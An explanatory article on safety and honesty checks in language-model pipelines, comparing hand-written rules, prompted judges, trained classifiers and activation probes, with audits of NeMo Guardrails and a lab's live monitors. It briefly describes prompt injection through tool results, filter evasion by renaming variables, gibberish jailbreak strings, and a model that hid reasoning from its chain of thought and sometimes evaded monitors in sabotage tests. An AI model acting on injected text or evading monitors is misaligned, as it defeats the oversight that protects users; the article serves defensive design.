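# Honesty and safety modules in language model pipelines: hand-written rules and trained components

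## What safety and honesty modules are and where they sit in a pipeline

Applications built on large language models usually include separate components that check the model's work. A *safety module* inspects the model's input, its output, or what the application is about to do with that output. If it finds a policy violation, it can block the item, change it or pass it to a person. An *honesty module* inspects the model's statements for unsupported claims or lies. Engineers tend to call both "guardrails".

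Many of these modules are hand-written rules, such as word lists, text patterns, spending caps and permission lists. Others contain a language model or a smaller trained model. Anyone building or evaluating a module has to ask why rules are so common, what they miss, and what it takes to replace them or add a trained component alongside them. These questions need separate answers for harmful content and for honesty, because the evidence for trained honesty detectors is much weaker than for trained detectors of harmful content.

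### One request, from message to log

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that acts for a user through tools such as send_email(to, body) and transfer(to, amount). Under its three policies, the assistant must never email personal information to a recipient outside an approved list, must keep its transfers to any one recipient within a daily cap, and must send nothing after the user revokes access.

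Suppose the user writes, "Pay this morning's invoice from the roofer and send Dana the receipt." An input check runs on that sentence first. The team can make the main model wait for the check to finish, or run both at once to save time. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, recommends waiting when starting the main model would be costly or risky.

The application then calls the model. The model has to search the mailbox to find the invoice, so the text of the roofer's email enters its context. An outsider wrote that text, and it may contain instructions aimed at the model (a "prompt injection"). A check on the user's sentence alone would miss them. Microsoft's Foundry documentation therefore lists the tool's response as a separate checkpoint, alongside the user's input, the proposed tool call and the final output. The Agent Control Specification, an open standard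 that Microsoft also publishes, adds the start and end of a session and the moments just before and after each model call, for a total of eight checkpoints.

Now the model proposes transfer(roofer, 480). No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text naming a tool and its arguments. Ordinary code will carry out the call. The check before the tool call is the last chance to stop the payment, which can't be reversed.

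Designs differ in what happens after a violation. Ray's gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, rule-based checks can also return corrective feedback so that the agent tries again. When the retries run out, the check blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history. The stricter guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) ends the run after one blocked call. It also *fails closed*, so an error, a timeout or an unreadable verdict counts as a block.

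A check's position in the pipeline determines which actions it can stop. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. An agent in the middle could therefore send money without passing either check. The guide recommends putting the check next to the tool that creates the side effect.

Finally, the assistant writes, "I paid the roofer $480 and sent Dana the receipt." An output check runs on this text before the user gets it. An honesty module fits naturally here because the sentence is a claim about what happened. The log holds the proposed calls, the verdicts and the results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers trace what agents do, describes checks that run on such records afterward, for debugging, audit and recovery. These checks come too late to stop the transfer,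 but they can show that it went to the wrong account.

### Modules and the model's own behaviour

A model may also refuse a harmful request by itself. Developers train it to do so, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This training changes the model's parameters, whereas adding a module does not. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey, *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, that a team can update or replace a module without retraining the model.

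A separate safety module can be useful even when the model can refuse harmful requests itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, argues that current training techniques are not robust enough against people who try to get around them. *AgentTrust* (2026) similarly argues that, for agents, an external verifier can catch mistakes that a trained model still makes. When an assistant declines a harmful request, a tester also needs to know whether the model refused or the module stopped it, because the next version of the model may not refuse.

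The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, resembles a rule but is not a module. Microsoft calls such instructions useful but unenforceable, because they sit in the same stream of text as the user's message, retrieved documents and any text an attacker has inserted. A developer can enforce a rule such as "Never transfer more than $500" by putting it in the code that executes transfers, whereas the model may not follow it if it appears only in the system prompt.

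### Four kinds of check

The daily cap is a clear example of a *rule*. The code keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and it allows a transfer the model proposes only if the new total would not exceed the cap. If the cap is $500 and the agent has already sent the roofer $100 that day, the code blocks a transfer of $480. The code checks the recipient, the amount, the stored total and the date, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. To build the rule, a programmer needs to state the condition and use a clock that the agent cannot tamper with, but does not need examples of past violations.

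The email policy is harder to enforce with code alone. Code can compare the recipient with the approved list, but deciding whether the body contains personal information requires understanding what it says. Ray assigns that decision to a judge that will sometimes be wrong.

That judge may be a *prompted judge*, a general language model that receives a written policy and an item to check and returns a verdict, with no training for the task. Building one can take minutes. In one example from OpenAI's guide, the entire policy is a sentence telling a model to detect requests for help with maths homework and answer true or false. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* is more elaborate. It receives the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments of the proposed call, and a description of the tool and its effects, and it returns "allow"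 or "block". The designers withhold the acting model's reasoning and any skill text (stored instructions for a task) that the agent has retrieved. According to Kramár and colleagues, using a judge as capable as the monitored model to check every interaction can double the cost.

To build a *trained classifier*, a team fits a model to labelled examples of violations and acceptable items, which stores the criteria in the model's parameters instead of a prompt. The classifier takes text and returns a violation score, commonly between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes classifiers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku, a small commercial language model. Their training data was synthetic, built around a written "constitution" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A team can therefore start from a written policy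 here too, but it must first turn the policy into examples. When a developer releases a trained classifier for others to use, people often call it a *guard model*.

An *activation probe* does not read text at all. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier on top of these numbers. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe multiplies each token's activations by a list of learned weights, averages the results over all *n* tokens, adds a constant and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

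score = σ( (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ + *b* )

Here *x*ⱼ stands for the activations at token *j*, *w* and *b* for the values learned in training, and σ for the squeezing function. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so the probe is the only extra computation. But the builder needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, so a team that rents its model through an interface returning only text cannot use a probe. Each model also needs its own probe. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which tests lie detection on four open models, trains a separate probe for each.

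### How to count a check's errors

A check's *miss rate* is the share of violating items it lets through, and its *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable items it stops. The figures in this table are invented.

| Invented example: 1,000 messages | Rule stops | Rule lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 9 | 891 | 900 |

The rule misses 40 of 100 violations (a 40% miss rate) and blocks 9 of 900 acceptable messages (a 1% false-block rate). It classifies 951 of the 1,000 messages correctly, which a vendor could advertise as 95% accuracy, though a check that never blocked anything would be 90% accurate.

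The share of messages that violate the policy also matters. If only 1,000 of a million messages are violations and both error rates stay the same, the rule stops 600 violations and 9,990 acceptable messages, so roughly 94% of the messages it stops are acceptable. In some fields, false blocks are hard to avoid however common violations are. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble common requests from people defending their own systems.

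A rule of this kind has one pair of error rates, while a check that returns a score has a pair for each possible *threshold*, the score above which the check acts. The team chooses the threshold, and a higher one means fewer false blocks and more misses. Ray shows that for each tolerated miss rate, the information available to the check sets a lower limit on the false-block rate. No wrapper or combination of checks that uses the same information can get below that limit. To reduce both rates beyond this limit, a team must give the check more information, such as earlier steps or the source of an argument. The result assumes that blocking does not change what happens next. If an agent responds to a block by trying another route, the assumption fails, and error rates from stored examples may be a poor guide to live behaviour.

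Researchers often use *AUROC* to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random violating item above a random acceptable one, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, prefer it to accuracy because a badly placed threshold can make a good ranking look poor. But because AUROC isn't tied to a threshold, a team can't use it to determine how many violations a detector will miss at the false-block rate users will tolerate.

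All these numbers measure how a check performs on the items it was tested on. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those items and the ones the check handles in use. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, although the policy had not changed. Attackers create such shifts on purpose. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that adversarial testing establishes that the attacks tried do not work, but not whether untried attacks would.

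### False statements, unsupported claims and lies

People often use "dishonesty" for different kinds of errors in an assistant's closing message, such as "I paid the roofer $480". If the bank rejected the transfer, that sentence is *false*, and the bank's ledger will show it. If the assistant adds that the roofer guarantees the work for ten years, but neither the invoice nor any other document mentions a guarantee, the claim is *unsupported*, though it may still be true. Detecting an unsupported claim requires the documents the assistant worked from and a way to compare the claim with their text.

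Researchers usually use "hallucination" for two kinds of failure. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality hallucination, where the text conflicts with knowledge of the world or can't be verified, from faithfulness hallucination, where the text departs from the material the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a faithfulness hallucination in which a summary says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, although the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. The two failures don't always occur together, since a summary that accurately repeats an error in its source is faithful but false.

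*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a *lie* as a statement that the model generating it believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to mislead. Under this definition, a model that answers "Toronto" when a user asks for a deliberately wrong capital of France has lied, while a model that consistently takes Toronto for the capital has made a mistake. Hopkins and colleagues also require the statement to be false.

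There is no record of what a model believes, so researchers infer it from behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues asked a model a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure, for example by giving it the role of a company's spokesman. They treated a contradiction between the two answers as a possible lie. Another language model, given the full facts, then reviewed these cases, and the review changed about a quarter of the labels. Some doubt remains even after such a review, because a prompt may change what a model believes for the length of a conversation. In that case, a contradiction between two contexts is weak evidence of a lie.

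The doubt hardly matters for the roofer's payment. We can check the ledger to see whether the sentence is false, and the roofer is still unpaid even if the model was only confused. What the model believes becomes important when nobody can look up the answer, as when Wang and colleagues question a model about a hidden goal they had trained it to pursue and deny.

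## What the tools in use contain: rules, prompted judges and trained models

A guardrail's name doesn't reliably show what kind of check it runs. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, has a check called "jailbreak detection heuristics". (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse.) NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* shows that this check needs a trained language model to run, although its name suggests hand-written rules. Anyone comparing or extending these tools therefore has to find out which component produces each verdict.

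### How to audit a tool

The configuration file determines which checks run, if any. NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations* describes three setups that come with NeMo, and the one named "default" passes every request to the model unchecked. A team could therefore install the toolkit and route requests through it without having any protection.

When the configuration turns on "self check input", the toolkit pastes each user message into a prompt that asks whether the message would make a language model break moderation policies. A general model answers yes or no. Code converts the answer to true or false, and after a "yes" the user sees "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." Nobody trained a model for this task, so the check is a prompted judge, even though ordinary code does the blocking.

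If the code is hard to follow, an auditor can identify the type of check by what a developer would have to change to get a different verdict on the same item. For a rule, the developer would change a pattern, a list or a number, and for a prompted judge, the wording of the prompt or the choice of model. For a trained classifier, they would usually change the training examples and retrain the model. Some checks depend on more than one of these, and the audit should record them all. It should also record the version and date, because maintainers can replace a pattern with a model and keep the name of the check.

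An auditor can't open a vendor's hosted service this way, but can change the input and see whether the verdict changes. *Guardrails*, a page in an online guide to agentic software engineering, describes a test by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues of Copilot, a coding assistant with a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. Given the opening of a well-known function, Copilot stopped after a few lines. When the researchers gave the variables French names, it wrote out the rest. The function did the same thing either way, so the filter was probably comparing text. Trained classifiers can also fail when the wording changes, so a test like this suggests a text-matching rule but doesn't prove there is one.

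The table applies the method to several tools. The NeMo rows follow the documentation for version 0.20.0, though NVIDIA had released 0.21.0 by the end of May 2026. The rows for two small honesty tools follow their developers' descriptions. Mattbusel documents a Python script with several add-ons in *LLM Hallucination Detector*, and Lekkas introduces HalluciGuard in *Beyond the Prompt*. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the safeguards on the company's flagship model.

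| Tool and check | What produces the verdict | Kind of check | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo: self-check of input or output | A general model answers a yes/no prompt | Prompted judge | 0.20.0 |
| NeMo: self-check of facts | A general model compares the answer with retrieved text | Prompted judge | 0.20.0 |
| NeMo: self-check for hallucination | A general model compares the answer with two extra answers | Prompted judge | 0.20.0 |
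| NeMo: injection detection | Text patterns | Rule | 0.20.0, and in newer documentation |
| NeMo: jailbreak heuristics | Fixed thresholds on a number from GPT-2 Large | Rule applied to a trained model's output | 0.20.0 |
| NeMo: jailbreak model | A random forest (a set of decision trees) reading a numerical summary of the text | Trained classifier | 0.20.0 |
| NeMo: content safety | Nemotron, Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma | Trained classifier | 0.20.0 |
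| NeMo: topic control | A trained model reading the developer's list of topics | Trained classifier with a written policy | 0.20.0 |
| NeMo: AlignScore and Lynx | Specialised models that compare the answer with sources | Trained classifier | 0.20.0 |
| Amazon Bedrock: content filters | One model for toxic prompts, one for injections and jailbreaks | Trained classifier | Undated description |
| LLM Hallucination Detector | Phrase lists, number patterns, word overlap | Rule | Undated, before 2.0 |
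| HalluciGuard | Language models, phrase patterns, documents, web search | Prompted judge and rule | 2026, before 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra: misuse monitor | Topic classifiers and probes, then a trained reasoning model | Trained classifier and activation probe | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra: misalignment monitor | "Classifiers" reading the model's reasoning and actions | OpenAI's term; method unspecified | September 2026 |

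### The mix inside NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA describes NeMo as combining its own trained models, community models, prompted self-checks and commercial services. Of the NeMo checks in the table, only injection detection uses only rules. It compares the main model's output with YARA rules, which are written in a pattern format that many security teams already use, and covers Python code, database queries, page templates and web scripts. It can reject the output or remove the offending text. In NVIDIA's newer documentation, *Agentic Security* describes the same approach.

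The jailbreak heuristics combine a rule with a trained model. The toolkit runs each message through GPT-2 Large, an old language model, to compute its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Fluent text has low perplexity and random characters have high perplexity. The toolkit then divides the message's length by its perplexity and blocks the message if the result is above 89.79, so the check targets long, fluent text. For example, a message with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100, so the check blocks it. At the same length, a message with a perplexity of 40 scores 50 and passes.

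NVIDIA chose 89.79 as the default threshold because it was the mean score of the jailbreaks in its test set. Some very high scores pull that mean up, and half of the jailbreaks score below 47.32. At this threshold the check catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks and blocks 7.44% of the acceptable messages. NVIDIA found mislabelled examples among the false blocks, so the true false-block rate may be somewhat lower. It expects significantly more false blocks on code and on languages other than English.

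NeMo pairs this with a perplexity check that works in the opposite direction. Attackers can use software to find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with a harmful request when placed before or after it. For messages of more than 20 words, the toolkit measures the perplexity of the beginning and the end, and blocks the message if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that the check catches 49 of 50 such attacks and blocks 0.04% of acceptable messages. The first figure is weak evidence because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so it was bound to catch nearly all of them.

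The self-checks rely on a model's interpretation, although their prompts can look like lists of rules. NVIDIA's longer sample prompt lists ten conditions for blocking a message and tells the model to treat them as "strict rules", but NVIDIA warns that the result depends strongly on how well the model follows the prompt. One condition is that the message contains code or asks the model to execute code, so a programming assistant that used the prompt unchanged would block its users' ordinary requests. NVIDIA offers the prompts only as a starting point.

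The fact-checking version can mislead an auditor in another way, because it returns a number from 0 to 1 that looks like a classifier's score. NVIDIA explains that the model behind it answers yes or no, and that the function returns a number only to match the format of other checks. The application refuses to give the answer if the number is below 0.5, and raising that threshold to 0.8 would not change which answers it refuses.

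When there are no source documents, NeMo generates two more answers to the same question and asks a model whether the original agrees with them. This can expose invented details that differ between answers, but it misses a mistake that appears in all three.

Hand-written rules also interpret the output of trained models. A guard model returns its verdict as text, and NeMo searches that text for keywords, blocking on "unsafe" or "yes" and allowing on "safe" or "no". Since "unsafe" contains "safe", an auditor has to read the code to see how it matches the keywords. A developer who writes a prompt in which "yes" means acceptable must also change this step, or the application will block acceptable items and allow violations.

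A model may also determine whether a check runs. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the developer turns on hallucination checking for questions about people. To recognise such a question, the toolkit finds similar sample messages and prompts a language model to identify the user's intent. If the model misclassifies the question, the hallucination check doesn't run.

Whether NeMo is "rule-based" therefore depends on its configuration. NVIDIA's "content-safety" configuration sends inputs and outputs to a trained model. The quickstart in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* uses a text-pattern check and a search for sensitive data. That search may combine rules with a trained model, because NeMo's sensitive-data tool can look for both email addresses, which a pattern can match, and people's names, which have no fixed form.

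NVIDIA lists 21 integrations for version 0.21.0 under the heading "Third-Party APIs". One is "Regex", which is pattern matching. Another is Guardrails AI, a separate framework, so auditing that entry requires examining that framework's code too. Market shares can't be inferred from the list, because a team may install every integration and turn on only the text patterns.

### Guard models that a small team can download

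Adding a trained classifier to NeMo takes little work. A developer gives the model's name and server address in a configuration file, adds one line to the input checks and one to the output checks, and supplies a prompt. The choices include Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard. The Nemotron model in the "content-safety" configuration has eight billion parameters and sorts text into 23 categories, including violence, hate and personal information.

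Guard models also often take a written policy as input. The sample prompt for ShieldGemma contains a policy that prohibits hate speech, dangerous content, sexually explicit material and harassment, with an exception for medical terms, and a question about whether the user's message violates it. NVIDIA's topic-control model takes guidelines that the developer writes, such as an instruction that a shop's assistant should not discuss competitors' products, and outputs "on-topic" or "off-topic". These models differ from a prompted judge because their makers trained them to judge text. A team can edit the policy without retraining the model, but it has to test whether the model applies the new wording correctly.

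Developers of small guard models now compete on speed and on avoiding false alarms, as well as on catching harmful text. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe a four-billion-parameter guard that screens prompts and replies in six languages. They report that its F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms, is within one point of the strongest open guard's, and that it flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts. They also estimate that it would return a verdict in a millisecond or less on a chip that their own company has designed but that nobody has yet manufactured.

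### What the small honesty tools measure

Mattbusel's detector takes an answer and returns a "hallucination probability" between 0 and 1. It calculates this number using *linguistic heuristics*, rules that treat features of the wording as signs of error. The script looks for confident phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt", and for hedges such as "possibly". It counts years, percentages, sums of money and large numbers, and treats a high concentration of these specific claims as suspicious. It also measures repetition, variation in sentence length, contradictory words such as "always" and "never", and how many words the answer shares with any context the developer supplies.

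None of these features shows whether a statement is true. "I paid the roofer $480" gets the same score whether the bank accepted the transfer or rejected it, because the text is identical. Word overlap compares the statement with outside text, but it doesn't measure what the words mean together. For example, "The regulator approved the vaccine in 2019" and "The regulator rejected the vaccine in 2019" share six of their seven words.

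Penalising confident wording can also penalise true answers and favour false ones. Mattbusel illustrates the detector with two answers about the Eiffel Tower. The detector gives a high hallucination probability to the one stating that the tower was "definitely built in 1887" and is "exactly" 324 metres tall. It gives a lower probability to the other, which places construction in the late 1800s, "possibly around 1889", and recommends checking official sources. The hedged answer is better here, since the tower opened in 1889, but the detector cannot check the date. The true statement "The tower definitely opened in 1889" contains a phrase on its overconfidence list, and the false statement "I believe it opened around 1925, but I'm not certain" is worded like the answer that scored well.

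The effect grows when an application uses the score to choose among answers. Mattbusel's sample code sends a model the same question up to three times, returns the first answer with a hallucination probability below 0.7, and labels it "verified", although no step compares the answer with evidence. If a plain, correct answer scores too high and a vague one passes, the user gets the vague one. A team that trained a model to get lower scores would teach it to hedge on everything, including what it gets right. Readers could then no longer use hedges to tell doubtful claims from solid ones.

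Mattbusel reports a miss rate of 28% and an AUROC of 0.81 on more than 1,000 hand-labelled answers, but doesn't say where the answers came from or who labelled them. The project also advertises a neural detector based on BERT, an early language model. Its folder listing includes "pre-trained model files", but Mattbusel states elsewhere on the page that the trained weights are not available, so an audit should record the detector as missing. Another add-on compares claims with a stored collection of facts. This is sounder than counting phrases, but the add-on relies on text patterns to find the claims and can check them only against facts that someone has entered.

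HalluciGuard depends more on models. A small language model splits an answer into separate claims, and a second model judges them. The tool can also compare each claim with supplied documents or web search results. It returns an overall trust score and marks claims as safe, medium or critical. Lekkas describes a version for OpenClaw, an agent framework, in which the tool checks an agent's intended actions before they run.

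HalluciGuard can use documents and search results, so it can catch errors that the wording alone doesn't reveal. It also includes linguistic heuristics, so some of the bias towards hedging may remain. Lekkas mentions infrastructure for fine-tuned local models but describes no detector trained to find false claims. The announcement gives no error rates.

### What OpenAI runs on live traffic

OpenAI relies much more on trained components. It screens all conversations with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. The screening uses a *cascade*, in which a check that needs little compute passes suspicious items to one that needs more. Fast classifiers first determine whether a message concerns one of these subjects. Some are activation probes, and others are updated versions of classifiers from earlier releases. If any of them flags the message, a reasoning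 model trained for safety decisions places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The system does not block a response for its subject alone, so a student can ask how viruses spread.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs probes on Astra's activations while it is writing. If the probes detect signs that harmful content is about to appear, the system pauses output to the user until a separate check confirms the harm or clears the response. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini take a similar approach.

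OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the misalignment monitor as a system of classifiers. It checks Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before and between actions) and its actions for signs of actions the user did not ask for, such as sending out sensitive data or making destructive changes. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, and *Path to Astra* warns that it may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

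According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all tool use in Astra's external deployment and uses significant compute. According to the system card, OpenAI does not apply the monitor in Chat Completions, a developer interface where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect the requests into one history or pause the conversation automatically. It also runs alongside the agent, so, unlike a cap in the payment code, it may step in only after a harmful action has finished.

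Monitoring the chain of thought is less reliable when a model can control what it writes there. OpenAI found that Astra has more of this control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes less incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, sent biology requests to Astra with safeguards on. The system allowed 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 33.8% and 1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio counted the model's own refusals as well as blocks, so these figures do not measure the monitors alone.

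### How wide the gap is

Small developers can use trained models, and large laboratories still use rules. A small team can add Nemotron Safety Guard by editing a few configuration files. OpenAI uses access lists for vetted security researchers and biologists, risk thresholds that send an account for further review, and limits on outgoing network connections.

Small teams are further behind on data, access and testing. OpenAI builds some of its test cases from production traffic and has specialists in biology and cybersecurity validate them. It also has access to its models' activations, which probes need. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, not counting the models that carried out the attacks. A team that downloads a guard model benefits from the maker's training data but still has to test the model on its own users' messages.

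NeMo can call two trained honesty components. AlignScore scores whether an answer is consistent with its sources, and Lynx, which comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, detects hallucinations. Both compare an answer with documents, so they check for unsupported claims rather than lies. Laboratories, too, monitor for harmful content more than for honesty. The live monitors that OpenAI describes for Astra target dangerous content and unauthorised actions, while its system card treats hallucination as something to measure when testing the model. A misuse monitor would let through a lie such as "I paid the roofer" because the claim contains nothing dangerous.

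## Why teams begin with hand-written rules

A team about to launch an assistant can write a word list or a spending cap in an hour. The team usually has no labelled examples, no graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most neural networks) and little tolerance for slow checks. It also wants verdicts it can repeat and explain, and its policy may change next week. Small guard models and cheaper judges have weakened some of these reasons for choosing rules, but not all.

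### Starting without labelled examples

Before launch, a team doesn't know what users will send and has no real messages to label, so it can't train its own classifier. It can still use hand-written rules, a prompted judge or a downloaded guard model, because none of these requires the team to label messages.

A lack of training examples is less of an obstacle for common harms. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) combined nine public collections into 43,523 prompts, a little over half of them malicious, and trained several small classifiers on them. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) started with only 1,000 public safety cases. They used a language model to rewrite each case in other formats, such as a longer conversation or a log of an agent's tool calls, and trained a guard with 0.6 billion parameters on the results. On three benchmarks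 in unfamiliar formats, its F1 averaged 45 points higher than that of the guard they started from. But public collections mostly cover jailbreaks, hate speech and similar harms, and don't include examples of when a particular shop may promise a refund. A team with an unusual policy therefore still starts without examples.

The shortage of labelled examples affects rules too, because a team needs them to measure a rule's errors. The open-source tool *hearsay* uses text patterns and code analysis to compare a coding agent's description of its work, such as "added tests", with the actual changes. Its developers say they have not established its false-positive rate on real projects. They won't recommend blocking on its "contradicted" verdict until at least 97% of its most serious accusations prove correct, on 100 or more labelled claims, although a sample configuration on the page that sets this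 condition blocks on that verdict.

### Delay and running cost

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, points out that an input check can often run unnoticed alongside the main model, but an output check may have to hold back text the model has already written.

The table below combines measurements from five papers. Majhi and colleagues timed small classifiers on jailbreak prompts. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that reads an *embedding*, a list of numbers that another model computes to represent a text's meaning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares a guard that writes out its reasoning with one that doesn't. *MCAIR* (2026) reports how long prompted judges take to assess agents,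 and *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports the cost of such judges. Inputs and hardware vary, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Check | Hardware | Input | Delay per check | Cost per million checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Ordinary processor | Jailbreak test prompts | Under 1 ms | Not estimated | Majhi and colleagues |
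| Classifier using word frequencies | 32-core server, no GPU | Jailbreak test prompts | 3.4 ms | About $0.20 | Majhi and colleagues |
| Decision-tree classifier | 32-core server, no GPU | Jailbreak test prompts | 49 ms | $2.77 | Majhi and colleagues |
| Neural classifiers, 0.13 to 2 billion parameters | A100 GPU | Jailbreak test prompts | 24–49 ms | $6.80–$13.54 | Majhi and colleagues |
| Embedding and small classifier | T4 GPU | Single prompts | 41 ms (median) | Not estimated | *Reflex-Guard* |
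| Guard with 8 billion parameters, verdict only | H100 GPU | Public test prompts | 70 ms | Not estimated | Islam and colleagues |
| Guard that writes out its reasoning first | H100 GPU | Public test prompts | 9.4 s | Not estimated | Islam and colleagues |
| Prompted judges: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Vendors' servers | About 1,200–5,500 tokens | 1–3 s | Not estimated | *MCAIR* |
| Prompted judges: three Qwen models | Amazon's servers | About 7,550 tokens | Not reported | About $1,360 | *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* |

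A team that needs a fast check and has no GPU can use a trained model instead of a rule. The word-frequency classifier takes 3.4 ms on an ordinary processor. On prompts from the same sources as its training data, its F1 is 0.964, compared with 0.974 for the largest neural classifier in the test, but it does far worse on jailbreaks from new sources. Using patterns to save time can reduce accuracy. When Majhi and colleagues put a pattern filter in front of the decision-tree classifier, the average delay fell from 49 to 32 ms, but F1 fell from 0.968 to 0.909.

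For a large guard, most of the delay comes from generating text. The eight-billion-parameter guard returns only a verdict, in 70 ms, while the model it learned from first spends more than nine seconds writing out its reasoning. A smaller guard isn't necessarily worse. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples, and the one that caught the most harmful text had four billion parameters, though it missed 16% of that text.

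Average times measured on a server can understate how long users wait. With one of *Reflex-Guard*'s classifiers, the slowest request in a hundred took about 326 ms, eight times the median. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter judge that takes 176 ms per item on an A100. But when another machine sent it 1,000 items one at a time over a network, the run took 18.1 minutes, or almost 1.1 seconds per item. NVIDIA reports that the first guardrail in its toolkit adds about half a second on average.

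Majhi and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that the machine is never idle. They also price runs on an A100 at the hourly rate for a cheaper GPU machine, so their estimates are probably too low. For a small application, idle time matters more than this pricing error, because the GPU machine in their estimate costs about $24 a day whether it checks ten messages or 10,000. The Qwen judges cost about 0.14 cents per call, so a team would have to make nearly 18,000 calls a day before renting the machine became cheaper.

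Competition is also reducing the price of judging. A *decision model* receives an item, a question and the permitted answers with each request, and returns a probability for each answer without writing text. Goldstuck reports in *Decision engines are the next big hype* that the start-up TypeSafe AI charges $0.042 per million input tokens for its decision model, Jev, while OpenAI charges $4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By early October 2026, OpenAI, AWS and Cloudflare had announced rivals. In Cloudflare's own tests, its faster model took 39 ms and Jev took 524 ms.

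### Repeatable verdicts and readable reasons

A hand-written rule always gives the same verdict on the same message, so an engineer investigating a complaint can replay the message and find the line of code that blocked it. A language model prompted to judge messages may give different verdicts on the same message, because it often chooses its words partly at random.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides indirect evidence of how much verdicts vary between runs, although not from a safety test. One rerun of a judge called Luna matched its original verdicts 2.5 percentage points more often than another rerun that used the original default settings. Since agreement can't exceed 100%, the rerun with default settings must have differed from the original on at least 2.5% of verdicts.

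A trained classifier with fixed parameters gives the same input the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. A team that needs repeatable verdicts therefore has a reason to avoid some prompted judges, but it doesn't have to use a hand-written rule. Repeatability can also help attackers, because a message that gets past a rule once will keep getting past it until someone changes the rule.

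Rules have a stronger advantage when an auditor asks for the reason behind a verdict. If an agent claims to have renamed a function everywhere, *hearsay* lists the files and lines where the old name remains. A reviewer can check each of the lines that caused the verdict.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its decision. Their guard model can list the phrases that make a prompt unsafe, for a total delay of 505 ms, or add a full account of its reasoning, for a total of 2.8 seconds. It writes the full account after giving its verdict, and it learned to do this by reproducing another model's reasoning. An auditor can read the explanation but can't use it to confirm why the guard blocked the message.

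A rule can block something for a poor reason even when it reports that reason accurately. Islam and colleagues give an example from a public test set in which a user asks how not to "bomb the test at school". A word filter could block that question and correctly report that it contained the word "bomb".

### Policies that change the same afternoon

When a company changes its policy, an engineer can edit a list and deploy it within minutes. Retraining a classifier takes longer. The training run itself may be short, and *Our Own Jev* reports 41.6 minutes on one GPU for its four-billion-parameter judge, but collecting and checking new labels can take much longer.

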